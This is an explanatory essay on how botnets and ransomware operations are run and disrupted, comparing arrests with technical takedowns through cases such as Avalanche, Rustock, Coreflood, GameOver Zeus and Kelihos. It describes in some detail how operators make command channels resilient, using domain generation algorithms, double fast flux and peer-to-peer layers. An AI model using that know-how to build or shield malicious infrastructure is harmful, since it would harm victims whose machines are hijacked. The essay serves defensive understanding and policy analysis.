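# Arresting the operators of botnets and ransomware, and what is lost when the attacker is an autonomous AI

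## How botnets are run and how they are shut down

A botnet is a network of infected machines controlled by someone other than their owners. The machines may be office computers, web cameras or home routers, and the owners usually don't know about the infection. Criminals use botnets to send spam, steal bank passwords, knock websites offline and install other malicious software, including ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the criminals can demand payment for the key. Ransomware operators often lease their software to affiliates, who break into victims' networks and share the ransom with them.

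Police forces, technology companies and researchers have tried for about two decades to shut these operations down. They have targeted machines, people and money, often all at once, and they disagree about which of these efforts had lasting results. If an AI agent attacked computers with no person directing it, police would have nobody to arrest, so it matters how much past success depended on arrests.

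### How a botnet works

A botnet needs a way to infect machines and a way to command them. The two are independent, according to lecture notes from the University of Maryland, so the operator (the person who runs the botnet) can change how it spreads without changing how it receives commands. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, describes the usual routes of infection. Operators send spam with malicious attachments, plant malware on websites so that it installs itself on visitors' computers, or scan the whole internet for devices with default passwords and unpatched flaws. CrowdStrike, the security company that led the technical work against the Sality botnet, reports in *Peer Pressure* (2026) that Sality, first seen in 2003, spread more like a classic virus. It attached itself to program files and travelled with them over shared drives and USB sticks, so new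 infections kept appearing with no effort from the operator.

An infected machine contacts the botnet's command and control (C2), which is the set of servers, domains or peer-to-peer channels that carry the operator's orders. The operator also uses C2 to send updates and new programs to install. In the simplest design, every machine connects to one server at a fixed address, so an operator who loses that server loses control of the botnet. If the malware looks up a domain name instead, the operator can replace a lost server by pointing the name at another one. When Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues studied botnet takedowns in *Beheading Hydras* in 2013, most botnets frequently used domain names, probably because such botnets are much easier to build and manage than peer-to-peer ones.

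Police can seize a domain name, though, so some developers build a domain generation algorithm into the malware. This formula produces a new list of meaningless domain names each day. The operator runs the same formula and needs to register only one of the names, while defenders have to block them all. Later versions of Conficker, a worm that infected millions of computers, generated 50,000 names a day.

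Peer-to-peer botnets have no central server. In the Sality botnet, each machine kept a list of "super peers", infected machines that anyone on the internet could reach and that passed orders along. Every 40 minutes it checked whether the peers on its list still answered. Those that answered gained reputation, and those that did not were eventually dropped. The orders were mostly lists of web addresses from which to download more malware. A cryptographic signature protected the downloads, so an outsider could not easily pass off a program as the operator's. But the botnet did not check the identity of peers, and defenders later used that gap to get into the network.

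*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) lists several ways to make money from a botnet, including data theft, bank fraud, ransomware, spam, cryptocurrency mining and "pay-per-install", in which other criminals pay the operator for access to the infected machines. The sums vary widely. Sality's main business in its last eight years was a program that detected copied cryptocurrency addresses and replaced them with the operator's own. CrowdStrike estimates that this program brought in at least $150,000. The ring behind GozNym, a program that captured online-banking passwords, tried to steal an estimated $100 million from more than 41,000 victims, according to *GozNym malware* (2019), a statement from Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation.

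Denial-of-service attacks flood a target with traffic. Websites known as booters sell them to people with no technical skill, at prices that start at a few dollars a month, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025). Some of the attack traffic comes from very large botnets. The operators of four botnets named Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad had hijacked more than three million devices by March 2026 and sold access to other criminals, according to the Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026).

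### The people who do the work

The GozNym case shows the jobs within a botnet operation in unusual detail. A leader recruited specialists from Russian-language forums. The developer built the malware and leased it out, and another member encrypted it so that antivirus programs would not recognise it. A spammer sent it to victims in emails made to look legitimate. "Account takeover specialists" then logged in with the stolen passwords and tried to move the money, and launderers supplied bank accounts to receive it. An outside contractor provided the servers. He was the administrator of Avalanche, a hosting network that served more than 200 criminals.

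Much of this work is dull. Collier and colleagues interviewed people who ran booters and read years of forum posts, and found that the interviewees spent most of their time on maintenance, such as renting and configuring servers or answering customers whose payments had failed. Competent server managers, who can find a new host after the old one bans them, are scarce. When one quits, a booter can quickly lose its reputation and then its customers. Light Blue Touchpaper's summary of the research, *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, argues that people leave this trade through burnout far more often than through the courts. If so, a botnet may continue with little disruption after the arrest of a customer or a launderer, but shut down when a bored administrator quits.

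### The levers, and what each one leaves behind

A takedown is any coordinated action meant to stop a malicious operation. The most common target is the C2 channel. Defenders can cut it or redirect it to their own server, called a "sinkhole", so that infected machines contact that server instead of the operator. If the botnet relies on domain names, the companies that register those names transfer them to the defenders. Against Conficker, a working group analyzed the malware, reconstructed the formula it used to generate domain names, and registered in advance all 50,000 names it produced each day.

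On August 31, 2026, CrowdStrike and its partners attacked Sality's lists of peers, because the botnet had no domain names or servers whose loss would have disabled it. They joined the network as ordinary members, used the 40-minute check to remove real super peers from each infected machine's list, and put sinkholes in their place. More than 15,000 infected machines lost contact with the operator. The operator could not repair the weakness because a new version of Sality would have had to compete with the old one for the same files.

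A sinkhole leaves the operator free to build another botnet. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, notes that authorities announced no arrests and that the operator, whom CrowdStrike places in the Russian region of Bashkortostan, may try to rebuild. A sinkhole also leaves machines infected, and malware that Sality had already installed stayed active. Operators who remain free can also try to retake the botnet. After defenders sinkholed the 600,000-machine Mariposa botnet in 2009, its operators bribed a domain registrar to return control to them.

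Seizing servers removes equipment and often yields evidence, such as a booter's customer database. But the infected machines stay infected and keep trying to reach a server, and the operator is free to rent a new one. Operators can recover in much the same way when other networks disconnect a whole hosting company. Spam fell by as much as two-thirds after McColo, a host that criminals favoured, was shut down in 2008, but it returned to normal as the botnets moved to other providers.

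Only removing the malware from victims' machines gives the owners back full control of them. Authorities sometimes remove it themselves. *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in November 2026 US officials removed Gootloader, which they blame for ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, from more than 100 servers. More often the owners have to remove the malware after a warning from their internet provider, and many don't. A year after the Avalanche takedown, 55% of the affected computers were still infected, according to Europol figures in PortSwigger's *1,500 malicious domains sinkholed and one suspect arrested in Belarus*. Removing the malware also leaves the operator free, and a machine that keeps the same weak password can be infected again.

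An arrest stops the person in custody from acting (incapacitation) and may scare others into stopping (deterrence). But it does not clean infected machines, as the DNSChanger case shows. This malware changed computers' settings so that servers run by the criminals answered whenever a user looked up a web address. On November 8, 2011, the FBI, NASA's inspector general and Estonian police arrested several of the people behind it, according to US-CERT's *DNSChanger Malware* (2012). A court order also covered the criminals' servers, but switching them off might have disconnected some four million people from the internet, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will You Lose Your Internet Connection on the 9th of July?*. The authorities therefore kept servers running for the victims until March 2012, and a court then extended the deadline to July 9. On July 5, nearly eight months after the arrests, about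 275,000 machines were still infected, according to SiliconANGLE's *FBI Operation Ghost Click will Shut Off Internet for Thousands* (2012).

An indictment is a formal charge, and the person it names may remain free abroad for years. When prosecutors announced the GozNym charges in May 2019, five of the accused were still on the run, including the malware's developer. An indictment takes away anonymity and makes travel risky, but the accused keeps the skills, the code and usually the money. Sanctions also require no arrest. They forbid people and companies in the sanctioning country from dealing with the person named, which can make it illegal for a victim to pay a ransom.

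The Kimwolf case shows that the legal steps against a suspected botnet operator can be months apart. In March 2026 police seized the botnet's infrastructure and searched the home of a 23-year-old suspect in Ottawa. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), they arrested him two months later under a US extradition warrant, and he still faced an extradition hearing and a trial. Any measure of what arrests achieve therefore has to count charges, arrests and convictions separately.

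The last method is to block payments. Spam makes money only if people buy what it advertises, and those payments have to go through a bank. In 2011, researchers who had followed three months of spam found that 13 banks handled 95% of the orders, according to eWeek's *Spammers Require Banks, Suppliers, Staff to Run Illegal Trade*. That is far fewer targets than millions of infected machines. But blocking payments leaves the machines, the code and the people untouched, and criminals look for another way to get paid. Vu and colleagues note that after PayPal closed accounts linked to booters in 2017, the booters' revenue dropped significantly and they moved to cryptocurrency.

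### What counts as lasting success

A takedown is a lasting success if the targeted operation does not return within twelve months. This test is stricter than the one implied by takedown announcements, which tend to call botnets "dismantled" on the day of the action. In June 2026 Europol and national police forces acted against StealC, a program that steals passwords, and two other malware networks, freezing money and servers and cleaning infected websites (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*). The June action fails the test because StealC was again among the targets of an international operation less than five months later (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). Whether the Sality takedown passes will not be known before the end of August 2027.

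A service can close permanently without reducing the number of attacks if its customers move to a competitor. Researchers call this displacement. Attacks can also fall even when the services return. After police seized 49 booter domains in December 2022, more than half of the sites came back, typically within a day, yet Vu and colleagues measured a 20–40% drop in attacks worldwide that lasted up to about six weeks.

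### Why the causes are hard to tell apart

Police seldom use one measure at a time. Ife and colleagues followed three malware operations that authorities targeted in late 2015. The action against Dridex combined an arrest with sinkholing and a campaign to clean infected machines, and the action against Dyre combined simultaneous arrests and seizures. Only the action against Dorkbot, a sinkhole and a seizure, involved no reported arrest. The December 2022 campaign against booters combined seizures and arrests with warning adverts and fake booter sites run by the police. If an operation goes quiet after several measures taken so close together, the timing alone cannot show which one caused it.

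Arrests also happen only where police cooperate. The GozNym prosecutions went ahead in Georgia, Moldova, Ukraine and the United States, while the accused Russians stayed free. Operators within reach of the police may differ from the rest in other ways. KrebsOnSecurity reads the criminal complaint in the Kimwolf case as showing that the suspect did little to separate his real identity from his criminal one. Someone that careless may also run a botnet that is easier to break by technical means alone. In a simple comparison of botnets whose operators went to jail with botnets whose operators did not, some of the apparent effect of arrests would therefore come from the operators' carelessness and from their living in countries whose police answer requests for help.

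## The case that arrests end botnets

Supporters of arrests argue that an operator who loses servers but stays free still has the code, the contacts and the experience, and now also knows how the defenders got in. According to Ife and colleagues, the fundamental problem with takedowns is that if a botnet does not come down completely, or its operators escape prosecution, they may revive it in a form that is harder to take down. After the 2016 operation against the Avalanche hosting network, Fernando Ruiz of Europol said that police had arrested "the top, the head of the snake". Satter (2016), in *Police make 5 arrests in 'unprecedented' cybercrime takedown*, contrasts that operation with earlier seizures, which took criminals' equipment but left the masterminds free to reorganize.

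If this view is right, an arrest must do something that a seizure or a sinkhole cannot.

### What an arrest can do

The most obvious effect of an arrest is incapacitation. After two large police operations in May 2024, the security consultant John Bambenek argued that an arrest takes a criminal "out of play", so the campaigns involved don't come back, according to Dark Reading's *Cops Swarm Global Cybercrime Botnet Infrastructure in 2 Massive Ops*. He said this depends on how much of the group the police caught.

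Police arrested one operator of the Dridex bank-fraud botnet in August 2015, and US authorities had served indictment notices on four more. Yet Ife and colleagues found that the network delivering Dridex grew from early October until the end of February, even during a 60-day sinkhole campaign by defenders. They suggest that the remaining operators knew what was coming and expanded either to prepare for it or to retaliate.

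An arrest may also remove a skill or a secret that the rest of the group cannot replace. Collier and colleagues found, for example, that server management skills were scarce among booters. Without Sality's cryptographic key, a successor would have struggled to install anything new on the infected machines. The chance of such a loss is probably the best reason for police to spend years looking for an administrator when they could arrest customers much sooner, though it is a weaker reason when the malware is a kit that anyone can buy.

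Police also collect evidence when they make an arrest, and a suspect who faces trial has a reason to cooperate. Chat logs, customer lists and payment records can identify people investigators didn't know about. Seized servers often hold similar records, though, so police can also identify such people without making an arrest.

Deterrence is the hardest effect to observe, because it acts on people the police have not caught. Casey Ellis, the founder of the security company Bugcrowd, told Dark Reading that the 2024 operations showed attackers that they face a capable and persistent opponent, which may well frighten some of them. But Ellis gave no measurements, and the history of a single botnet cannot provide any, because criminals who quit out of fear rarely say so.

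### Avalanche before the arrests

Avalanche is an unusually good test of these ideas because German police let a researcher study the data they had collected. In *Behind the Botnet*, Miedema (2022) used copies of servers, intercepted traffic and the administrators' databases to work out how the business ran.

Avalanche sold other criminals a way to hide their servers behind several layers of machines. The outer layer was made up of hijacked computers with weak passwords. These passed victims' traffic to rented servers, which forwarded it to the machines where Avalanche's customers kept their malware and stolen data. When an infected computer looked up a domain name, it received the address of one of the hijacked computers. That address kept changing, and so did the address of the server that answered the lookup. Because of this technique, called "double fast flux", defenders gained little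 by blocking one address or shutting down one machine.

The administrators also prepared for losses. They regularly tested their machines, checked their domains against a public blocklist and apparently backed up the central server every two hours. They rented servers from many hosting companies and registered domains under false or stolen identities.

Customers paid only $25 to $35 for a domain and $100 to $150 for a server. Miedema estimates from eight months of account records that these sales brought in about $7,500 a month, and counts 59 customers in the data, far fewer than the 200 or more that prosecutors reported. According to the US Department of Justice's *Avalanche Network Dismantled in International Cyber Operation*, Avalanche's clients operated as many as 500,000 infected computers a day, and the attacks caused far larger losses, estimated in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

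The service had also survived years of technical countermeasures. Researchers first saw it in December 2008, and the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, attributed two-thirds of all phishing attacks in the second half of 2009 to it. When defenders tried to get its domains suspended, the administrators registered names with companies that were slow to act on complaints. They later moved from phishing to distributing malware.

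German police began investigating in 2012, after a wave of ransomware, but three years later they still had not identified the people in charge. Eurojust's *Operation Avalanche* (2017) reports that the authorities had planned to act in 2015 but postponed the operation until late 2016 to identify the perpetrators. They let a network that was harming people every day run for roughly another year so they could make arrests. According to Miedema, the investigators' main goal had become to arrest two administrators, whom they regarded as the technical masterminds.

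### The raid, the escape and the blocked domains

On November 30, 2016, police arrested five people, searched 37 premises and seized 39 servers. Hosting companies took another 221 servers offline after receiving abuse notices. Authorities and domain registries seized, blocked or sinkholed more than 800,000 domains.

Police lost their most important suspect within days. Gennady Kapkanov, the alleged leader, reportedly fired a Kalashnikov through his front door in the Ukrainian city of Poltava as officers prepared to raid his home, then tried to escape from his fourth-floor balcony. Police arrested him, but a judge ordered his release because prosecutors had not filed the proper charges, according to Krebs on Security (2016). Kyiv Post's *Poltava prosecutors release cybercriminal wanted by FBI, Europol* dates the release to December 2 and reports that he promptly disappeared.

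Ukrainian police did not find him again until February 2018, according to C4ISRNET's *Ukraine police say they've rearrested cybercrime ringleader* (2018). He had been hiding with a fake passport, an Interior Ministry spokesman said in Interfax-Ukraine's *Hacker wanted by 30 countries arrested in Ukraine* (2018). A court then ordered him held for 60 days. In May 2019 he was facing prosecution in Ukraine.

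While Kapkanov was missing, the defenders kept control of the domains because the malware used domain generation algorithms, and anyone else who registered the right name could have sent orders to the machines that remained infected. A year after the raid, more than half of the infected machines worldwide had not been cleaned. In Germany, infections had fallen to around 40% of the original number, according to the BSI, the country's federal cybersecurity agency.

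The partners therefore blocked the names in advance, as defenders had done with Conficker, and repeated the work each year. The Shadowserver Foundation's *Avalanche 1,2,3…* (2018) gives the totals as 832,000 names in 2016, 840,000 in 2017 and 854,000 in 2018. Shadowserver, a nonprofit that operates sinkholes, had hoped the third round would be unnecessary. In August 2018, a Russian domain that the partners had been unable to acquire came up for sale. Shadowserver bought it and pointed it at a sinkhole, and infected machines at more than two million internet addresses tried to connect. Most of the traffic came from Andromeda, a malware family that the partners had added in 2017. If a criminal had bought the domain, those machines would have connected to the criminal instead.

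The 2019 round of blocking covered five years at once and almost two million domain names, according to Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues (2020), in *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints*. They built software to help investigators separate criminal registrations from legitimate websites whose names happened to match the malware's output. They write that the blocking was meant to prevent Avalanche from "respawning", so the people running the takedown evidently did not think the arrests were enough.

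### How much of Avalanche's end the arrests explain

Avalanche did not return within twelve months, so the takedown was a lasting success. But Kapkanov's detention cannot be the reason, because he was at large for all but the first two days of that year.

Being a fugitive may still have stopped him. Ukrainian police had published his photograph, and he could not easily go back to advertising on the forums where he had found his customers. To rebuild, he would have had to hijack new machines and persuade those customers to trust a service whose records the police now held, for revenue that had never been large. Miedema reports that police also arrested the second administrator, and the group may have missed that person's skills. Europol declined to name the people it had arrested or say where, so it is hard to know how many of them stayed in custody.

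The blocked domains explain more, because they kept the infected machines away from Kapkanov, his customers (many of whom were still free), and any stranger who might have wanted them. Le Pochat and colleagues report that investigators classed 1,145 of the names already registered by the 2017 round as malicious, and another 402 in 2018. Some of those registrations may have had nothing to do with Avalanche's former users, but if even a small share were connected to them, people were trying to reach the old botnets a year or two after the raid.

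Avalanche collapsed only after police pursued the people behind it, although defenders had been suspending its domains since 2009. Supporters of arrests can cite this, but the technical measures had changed just as much as the policing. The early suspensions removed domains that criminals were already using, whereas the 2016 operation blocked a year's worth of names before anyone could register them and took some 260 servers offline. Eurojust links the network's collapse to the analysis of more than 130 terabytes of captured data, which showed investigators how the servers fitted together.

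### The investigations that followed

Avalanche is stronger evidence that one case leads to others. The 2016 operation left out Andromeda because the FBI had been investigating it since 2015 and did not want to alert its operators. Andromeda infected computers and then installed other criminals' malware on them, up to 80 families in all. On November 29, 2017, police in Belarus arrested a suspect, and authorities seized or shut down seven control servers in six countries and sinkholed 1,500 domains, according to the Shadowserver Foundation's *Avalanche year two, this time with Andromeda* (2017). IBTimes UK's *What is Andromeda?* reports that Europol said findings from the Avalanche case had supported the investigation.

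The suspect, an alleged operator, also sold copies of Andromeda for $500 and updates for $10, according to Belarusian state media cited in iTnews' *Police, security vendors take down Andromeda botnet*. His arrest could stop the updates, but buyers would still have the copies he had already sold. Infected machines at about two million addresses contacted the sinkholes in the first 48 hours. A year later Shadowserver still found the number of infections high and the clean-up "disappointingly slow", although the botnet could no longer distribute other malware.

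The GozNym prosecutions came out of the same evidence. The ring's leader and his technical assistant had been Avalanche customers. The US Department of Justice's *GozNym Cyber-Criminal Network Operating Out of Europe Targeting American Entities Dismantled* describes how American and German investigators shared their evidence so that other countries could prosecute suspects whom the United States could not extradite. Courts later sentenced three members of the ring, according to NetSec.news' *Three Members of Goznym Banking Trojan Gang Sentenced*.

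Farkhad Manokhin, an alleged money launderer in the GozNym case, got away much as Kapkanov had. Police in Sri Lanka arrested him at the request of the United States in February 2017. He was released on bail during the extradition case and fled to Russia that December. Both men would count in a tally of arrests, though neither stayed in custody for long.

It is also hard to tell how much of this evidence came from arrests. Miedema notes that German investigators had found a database of 18 million stolen email addresses and passwords in 2014, well before anyone was in custody, and the FBI opened the Andromeda case a year before the Avalanche raid. Monitoring and seizing servers would have produced many of the same leads. Arrests and house searches probably helped most when investigators needed to connect a forum nickname to a real person.

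### Mariposa and Bredolab

Mariposa offers a simpler comparison because defenders first tried to shut down the botnet while its operators were free. Two security companies, Defence Intelligence and Panda Security, led that effort in December 2009. The operators regained control through bribery, then launched a denial-of-service attack against the defenders. By March 2010 Spanish police had arrested three men who ran the botnet, according to eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns* (2011), and the operators did not regain control again.

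This is about as close as the early cases come to showing the same botnet with and without arrests. While the operators were free, they recovered the botnet within weeks, as the theory predicts. But the arrests were not the only change, because the defenders had also taken the domains back. The recovery had depended on a registrar that accepted a bribe, and a more honest one might have kept the operators out without any arrests.

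eWeek also presumed that Mega-D, a spam botnet, was dead after the FBI arrested its alleged mastermind, Oleg Nikolaenko, in late 2010. But that judgment dates from April 2011, too early for the twelve-month test.

The Bredolab case is much less favourable to arrests. In October 2010 Dutch police seized the botnet's 143 control servers after watching them from the inside for about a month, and had the suspected operator, an Armenian, arrested shortly afterwards. Supporters of arrests usually ask for this, the alleged leader and the servers taken almost at once. Within days other criminals had set up new control servers and regained contact with the infected machines, according to the Internet Governance Project, a group that studies internet policy. Six months later researchers at the security company Blue Coat were still finding new samples of the malware.

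Arresting Bredolab's operator could not help much through incapacitation or the loss of a rare skill. Bredolab was sold as a kit, so other people already knew how to run it, and they could still use the infected machines. The Internet Governance Project compares the arrest to that of a drug dealer who is soon replaced, and argues that the real work is cleaning victims' computers.

It also disputes the police's claim that Bredolab had infected 30 million machines. Microsoft's security tools had detected at most 1.5 million since the start of 2009, and the project's own rough estimate was three million. The police had probably counted internet addresses, and a single computer may use many over time. The Avalanche and Andromeda figures, which also count millions of addresses, may overstate the number of machines for the same reason. A smaller botnet would make the clean-up look more achievable,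 so internet providers might be more willing to attempt it.

### Dyre and the problem of successors

Dyre, a program that stole online-banking credentials, seems to be better evidence than Bredolab that arrests end botnets. Russian authorities arrested suspected operators in Moscow raids around November 18, 2015, and Dyre soon disappeared.

Ife and colleagues looked for the effect in download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security products, sampled one day a week for a year. They found almost no downloads of Dyre itself, possibly because it changed its files too often for antivirus programs to recognize them. They instead tracked Upatre, a program criminals used to install Dyre. Upatre's network grew until the week before the raid and then shrank rapidly until late December. The timing is consistent with the raid having an effect, but they could not establish how arresting Dyre's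 operators would have reduced downloads of a separate program that spread mostly by email.

Upatre, whose operators had lost a major client, also recovered in part. From mid-April 2016 it used more domains than it had over the winter. Before the raid it had relied heavily on email services to reach victims. Now it used a file-hosting site and large batches of Russian domains that an algorithm had probably generated, including 139 on a single day in April.

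The larger objection is that the raid may not have stopped the people behind Dyre. Russia has announced no convictions, and it is unclear how long any of the suspects stayed in custody. In the autumn of 2016, less than a year after the raid, researchers discovered TrickBot, a banking trojan that had evolved from Dyre. Police were still trying to shut it down in 2024.

The Moscow arrests gave bank customers less than a year's relief from this line of malware. The arrests were a lasting success if Dyre and TrickBot are separate operations, but if TrickBot was Dyre under a new name, the operation came back within that year.

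Supporters of arrests can reasonably answer that a raid without a known conviction does not show what happens when police keep the operators in prison. They can count Dyre as another example of criminals who were left free and built something stronger. But they could give the same answer after any failure, by saying that police held too few people or released them too soon. The claim that arrests end botnets can be tested only if its supporters specify in advance who must be in custody and for how long.

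## The case that technical disruption does the work

Supporters of technical operations start from the fact that an operator who cannot reach the infected machines has no botnet, whether or not the operator is in prison. If defenders cut every channel at once and keep them all cut, the operator has to start again with new infections, new servers and customers who have just lost their access, and may decide it isn't worth the effort.

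Three American-led operations between 2011 and 2014 support this view by having shut down the Rustock, Coreflood and GameOver Zeus botnets while the operators were free. In the first two cases, the authorities did not know who the operators were. But similar operations against Kelihos and TrickBot had little lasting effect, so supporters also have to explain why cutting the command channel works on only some botnets.

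### Rustock

Rustock sent spam, much of it for counterfeit medicines. Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011) puts the botnet at about a million infected computers and up to 30 billion emails a day. The malware's code contained the IP addresses of its control servers, so suspending domain names would not disable it. Defenders had to seize all the servers before the operator could move to new ones.

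Microsoft sued the unnamed operators, partly because their spam abused its trademarks. A federal judge then allowed the company to seize the servers' hard drives and reroute their addresses. On March 16, 2011, two US marshals, two forensics experts and a Microsoft lawyer arrived at a hosting company in Kansas City with the court papers, according to Krebs on Security (2011). The operation took servers from five hosting companies in seven US cities. Network providers cut off the control addresses, Dutch police helped dismantle servers abroad, and China's computer emergency team helped block domain names that the operators might have used to rebuild. The hosting companies had no notice, and Threatpost's *Rustock* points out that this left the operators no chance to move anything.

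Police had nobody in custody. That July Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to an arrest, which shows how little it knew about the operators. Yet Rustock did not return. The number of internet addresses with infected machines fell from 1,601,619 in March to 702,860 in June, according to ITPro's *Microsoft chops Rustock botnet in half*. The machines that were still infected had no server to receive commands from.

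The disruption of Rustock is probably the clearest evidence for the technical approach. It is almost the reverse of the Bredolab case, in which the botnet came back despite an arrest. Rustock apparently belonged to one person or group, unlike Bredolab's kit, so nobody else was ready to take over.

The seizure explains why that botnet stopped operating, but not why its operators never built another, since they still had their code and presumably their money. The lawsuit and the reward may have frightened them, which would be deterrence without an arrest. Alternatively, spam may no longer have paid well enough to justify starting from nothing.

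### Coreflood

Krebs on Security reports that the Coreflood botnet stole banking passwords and had infected about 378,000 PCs by 2008, including some in hospitals and government agencies. The US government sued 13 "John Does", defendants it could not name. On April 12, 2011, it seized five control servers and the botnet's domain names, and the FBI put substitute servers in their place.

Unlike a typical sinkhole, the FBI's servers sent a command to stop the malware whenever an infected computer in the United States contacted them for instructions. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) explains that this was possible because Coreflood was old and did not check who had sent a command. Many newer botnets do check, so this method would fail against them.

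The stop command did not remove Coreflood from infected computers. Whenever a computer restarted, the malware started again, requested instructions and received the stop command again. But while it was cut off from its operators, it could not update itself, and regular updates had kept it ahead of antivirus programs. This gave antivirus companies time to catch up.

The court order applied only in the United States, so the FBI sent no stop command to infected machines abroad, although they also lost contact with the criminals. *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) reports that in ten days the daily number of signals from infected machines fell by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% elsewhere. Most of the decline therefore seems not to have depended on the stop command. The difference between the two declines is hard to interpret,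 because the FBI had also warned more victims at home than abroad. The number of signals is also only a rough measure of infected machines, because a computer sends one each time it restarts.

The stop command could still matter a great deal to individual victims. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the malware was no longer running, staff could concentrate on repairs without data leaking.

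The FBI also used the botnet's own commands to remove the malware, but only where the owners agreed. It obtained written consent from 24 organisations and other victims it could identify, then sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to their machines. None of these victims reported harm, according to Krebs on Security. This cautious approach reached only a small part of a botnet that had included hundreds of thousands of computers.

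By June the decline had levelled off and the FBI wanted to shut down its substitute server. It told the court that Coreflood would then start running again on any machine that still had it, but that the seized domain names would keep the criminals from contacting those machines. The operators were still unidentified. No later Coreflood botnet is known, so this case also passes the twelve-month test without any arrests.

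### GameOver Zeus

Rustock and Coreflood both depended on central servers that a court could order someone to hand over. GameOver Zeus was harder to disrupt because its operators had built it to survive this kind of takedown. They used it to steal more than $100 million, mainly from company bank accounts, and to spread Cryptolocker, an early and very profitable ransomware program.

*Gameover Zeus* (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015) describes a botnet with several layers. Ordinary infected computers kept lists of their neighbours and passed software updates to one another. The operators picked some of these computers as "proxy nodes", which carried stolen data up to the criminals and commands back down. Another layer of proxies hid the central servers. If a machine could not reach its neighbours, it used a domain generation algorithm that produced 1,000 domain names a week under six top-level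 domains, including .com and .ru.

Earlier attempts had failed because researchers corrupted the lists of neighbours but did not know about the proxy nodes, so the machines could still reach the criminals. One of the people behind the 2014 operation told Krebs on Security (2014) that the criminals had studied each attack and then strengthened the botnet. They had also overreacted in places, adding features that defenders could later use against them.

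The 2014 operation targeted the botnet's layers together. *Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Delivers Remarks* gives the order of events. On May 7 Ukrainian authorities seized and copied key control servers in Kyiv and Donetsk. On May 19 prosecutors in Pittsburgh obtained sealed charges against Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian accused of running the botnet, and on May 28 a court allowed them to redirect the infected machines. The takeover began two days later, alongside server seizures in seven countries.

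First the defenders joined the network and replaced the entries in each machine's list of neighbours with the addresses of their own sinkholes. This stopped updates from spreading between machines, but stolen data could still travel through the proxy nodes. A machine looked for a new proxy only when its current one stopped working, so the defenders needed internet providers to help make the existing ones unreachable. They also calculated the fallback domain names in advance and had registries point them to a server that handed out a list of safe neighbours. The court ordered internet providers to block connections to the Russian domain names.

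Accounts differ on whether the operators resisted. The researcher interviewed by Krebs was surprised that they had not. But Caldwell described countermeasures "in real time" over the weekend, and Elliott Peterson, the FBI agent who led the investigation, told Motherboard (*How the FBI Took Down the Botnet Designed to Be ‘Impossible’*) that Bogachev noticed within an hour and fought for control for four or five hours. If Peterson is right, a skilled operator who was free, online and aware of the attack still lost the botnet.

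The criminals lost control of more than 300,000 computers that weekend. In July nearly all the active machines were contacting only the court-approved server, and the number of infections had fallen by 31%, according to *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. Cryptolocker could no longer encrypt files on newly infected computers. A little over a year after the takeover, Peterson said about 30,000 machines were still infected with GameOver Zeus. Police have never arrested Bogachev.

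The criminals tried again with a new version of Gameover Zeus, which researchers saw spreading through spam on July 10, 2014. It no longer used the peer-to-peer network and relied instead on a new list of 1,000 domain names each day. Dell SecureWorks' *Gameover Zeus re-emerges without peer-to-peer capability* reports that 177 infected machines contacted one of those domains within twelve hours of the researchers taking it over. On July 25, after a large spam campaign, another team counted 8,494 victims, according to TechCentral.ie. An analyst on that team, quoted by Security Affairs, expected the growth to continue "well into the future" unless police prosecuted the people responsible.

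Secureworks' *Banking botnets persist despite takedowns* found that activity from Zeus and its variants decreased in the second half of 2014, although Bogachev remained free. But the banking programs Dyre, Dridex and Vawtrak grew steadily over the same months, so bank customers may have gained much less than the collapse of one botnet suggests.

Whether GameOver Zeus passes the twelve-month test depends on what counts as the operation. Its operators never regained the captured network. If the same people released the July version, they were operating again within six weeks, but at a small fraction of their former size. That is a weaker result than Rustock's, but it is little evidence that an operator who has not been arrested can simply rebuild.

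### Kelihos.B

Tillmann Werner, one of the researchers who took GameOver Zeus from its operators, had used much the same method two years earlier against Kelihos.B, a peer-to-peer botnet that sent spam. On March 21, 2012, a team from four organisations began feeding false lists of neighbours to the infected machines. Seifert (2012), in *Kelihos.B/Hlux.B botnet takedown*, reports that the team gained control of more than 129,000 machines and that the gang abandoned its control servers two days later. The operators had responded with a new version of their software, but Werner said they would have needed to release it within 10 to 15 minutes to save the botnet, according to Dark Reading's *Deja Vu*.

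The Kelihos takedown worked as an attack on a network, but Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013) reports that the operators had a replacement running in less than a day. Most security companies described the replacement as a new botnet, Kelihos.C. Seculert, an Israeli firm, said that it was the old one and that a worm on Facebook was still spreading it. Facebook replied that a separate botnet was installing Kelihos and that very few Facebook users were infected.

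The supply of machines matters more than the name. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that the takedown team was confident the operators were buying access to infected computers through pay-per-install schemes. Losing more than 100,000 machines does much less harm to operators who can buy replacements. GameOver Zeus also used outside suppliers to spread, but its network had taken years to build and served a complicated fraud business, which may be why its successor stayed small.

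Microsoft had already disrupted an earlier version of Kelihos in 2011, and the operators rebuilt it within weeks. Krebs linked Kelihos to a spammer who used the name Peter Severa, and presented evidence that Severa had also run Waledac, a botnet Microsoft took down in 2010. Severa denied using botnets. If Krebs was right, one person lost three networks in about two years and returned each time. In April 2017 Spanish police arrested Peter Levashov, whom US prosecutors identified as Severa, while the FBI sinkholed the version of Kelihos then in use.

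In 2012, Gunter Ollmann of the security company Damballa wrote that defenders must "take out the criminals at the top" because anything else only delays them, according to eWeek's *Kelihos botnet still at work, security experts say*. The following year, Damballa's chief technology officer, Brian Foster, said that many takedowns missed the backup channels and collected no evidence that police could use, but that a more careful operation could succeed.

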